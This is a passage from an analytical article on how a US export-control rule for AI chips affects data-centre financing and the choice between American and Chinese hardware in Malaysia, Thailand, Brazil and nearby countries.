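Banks also have reason to look closely at who owns an operator. According to Faisal, BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk is an operator's mix of customers, more than its location. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money.

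Analysts at the rating agency S&P wrote on 24 November that lenders would probably remain careful even if Washington reversed the rule, because they had seen how far American policy could reach. Singapore loan bankers expected financing for AI chips in the region to slow by six to twelve months.

### Who may gain

American cloud companies are exempt from the country licence, and they can also take over space that Chinese tenants leave and rent spare capacity more cheaply. Oracle, which runs ByteDance's cluster in Johor, has more to lose than competitors that never had such a customer.

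Operators without Chinese tenants should be able to borrow more easily than DayOne or Aolani can. But a Malaysian-owned operator that serves only local banks still needs a licence for new chips, and it now has to compete with every operator trying to replace a Chinese customer. Judging by YTL Power's share price, investors did not expect local ownership to be an advantage.

Countries not on the list may also win projects. Two days before BIS issued the rule, 황 cited a report by The Information that the rule would cover seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, but the final version includes neither. Norway, Vietnam or India can gain data centres for American, European or local users, but the remote access control applies there too, so they cannot easily take over the Chinese business that Johor loses.

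### Will the countries accept American terms?

Their first responses suggest that they will. Singapore is negotiating "trusted access", and Malaysia told its operators to comply and stop serving the companies on the Megaspeed blacklist. Malaysia's export permits of July 2025 and G42's move away from Chinese equipment are precedents.

Malaysia also approved more investment from American companies than from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 60 billion ringgit against about 38 billion. Operators are adjusting as well. In February, nine months before Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, Bridge told its lenders that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company at a Malaysian data centre.

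But the countries can comply with American conditions on chips without taking America's side. China's 38 billion ringgit is too much for Malaysia to ignore, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has refused to keep Chinese investors out. The countries also need something in return for complying. If BIS takes months to approve a server for a Thai university, governments will find it harder to justify cooperation at home.

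### Will they buy Chinese hardware?

The history of 5G networks supports this prediction. Washington spent years urging other governments to avoid Huawei's equipment. Singapore's main operators chose Ericsson and Nokia in 2020, but Brazil let its operators use Huawei, and Thai and Indonesian companies also bought from it. Malaysia built its first national network with Ericsson, but the operator of its second chose Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, despite American and European warnings.

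The comparison with 5G has a serious weakness. Huawei's 5G equipment was good, cheap and available in large quantities, and the United States had no comparable product to withhold. American AI chips are much better than Huawei's, and Huawei cannot make enough even for China.

Malaysia has already shown how difficult the switch would be. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The ministry retracted the remarks about Huawei the next day, and the trade ministry said the government had not endorsed the project. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. A week earlier, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A data centre that bought them could endanger its supply of Nvidia chips, and perhaps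 its loans, because banks are writing export controls into their contracts.

There is more evidence of Chinese hardware in Thailand. Yicai Global reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up AI cloud zones there. Huawei has little access to Nvidia's chips, so its zone probably runs on its own Ascend chips. But Huawei using its own chips in its own cloud is weaker evidence than a Thai company choosing them over Nvidia's would be. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older Ascend chips to customers in Thailand and the Gulf, but had not completed a sale.

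Of the five governments, Brazil's has gone furthest toward Chinese suppliers, by including Huawei in its August AI plan. But it did so before the November rule, and it still wants American-designed chips for its largest supercomputer.

Chinese tenants might also bring Chinese chips. The remote access control covers American chips, so a landlord in Johor would not need that licence for a hall that a tenant filled with Ascend servers. Chen Jingwei, a data centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects some operators to try Chinese chips but says the chips need time to mature. A senior industry source told the same publication that Chinese companies would use domestic servers for new data centres in China next year, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns. As long as these companies are short of chips at home, they have little reason to send many to Johor, except to serve users in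 the region.

Over the next year or two, the five countries therefore look much more likely to accept American terms than to rely on Chinese chips, with some Chinese hardware in Brazil and in Chinese companies' own cloud services. This could change if Huawei has chips to spare, especially if local buyers with no Chinese customers are still waiting for American licences when it does.
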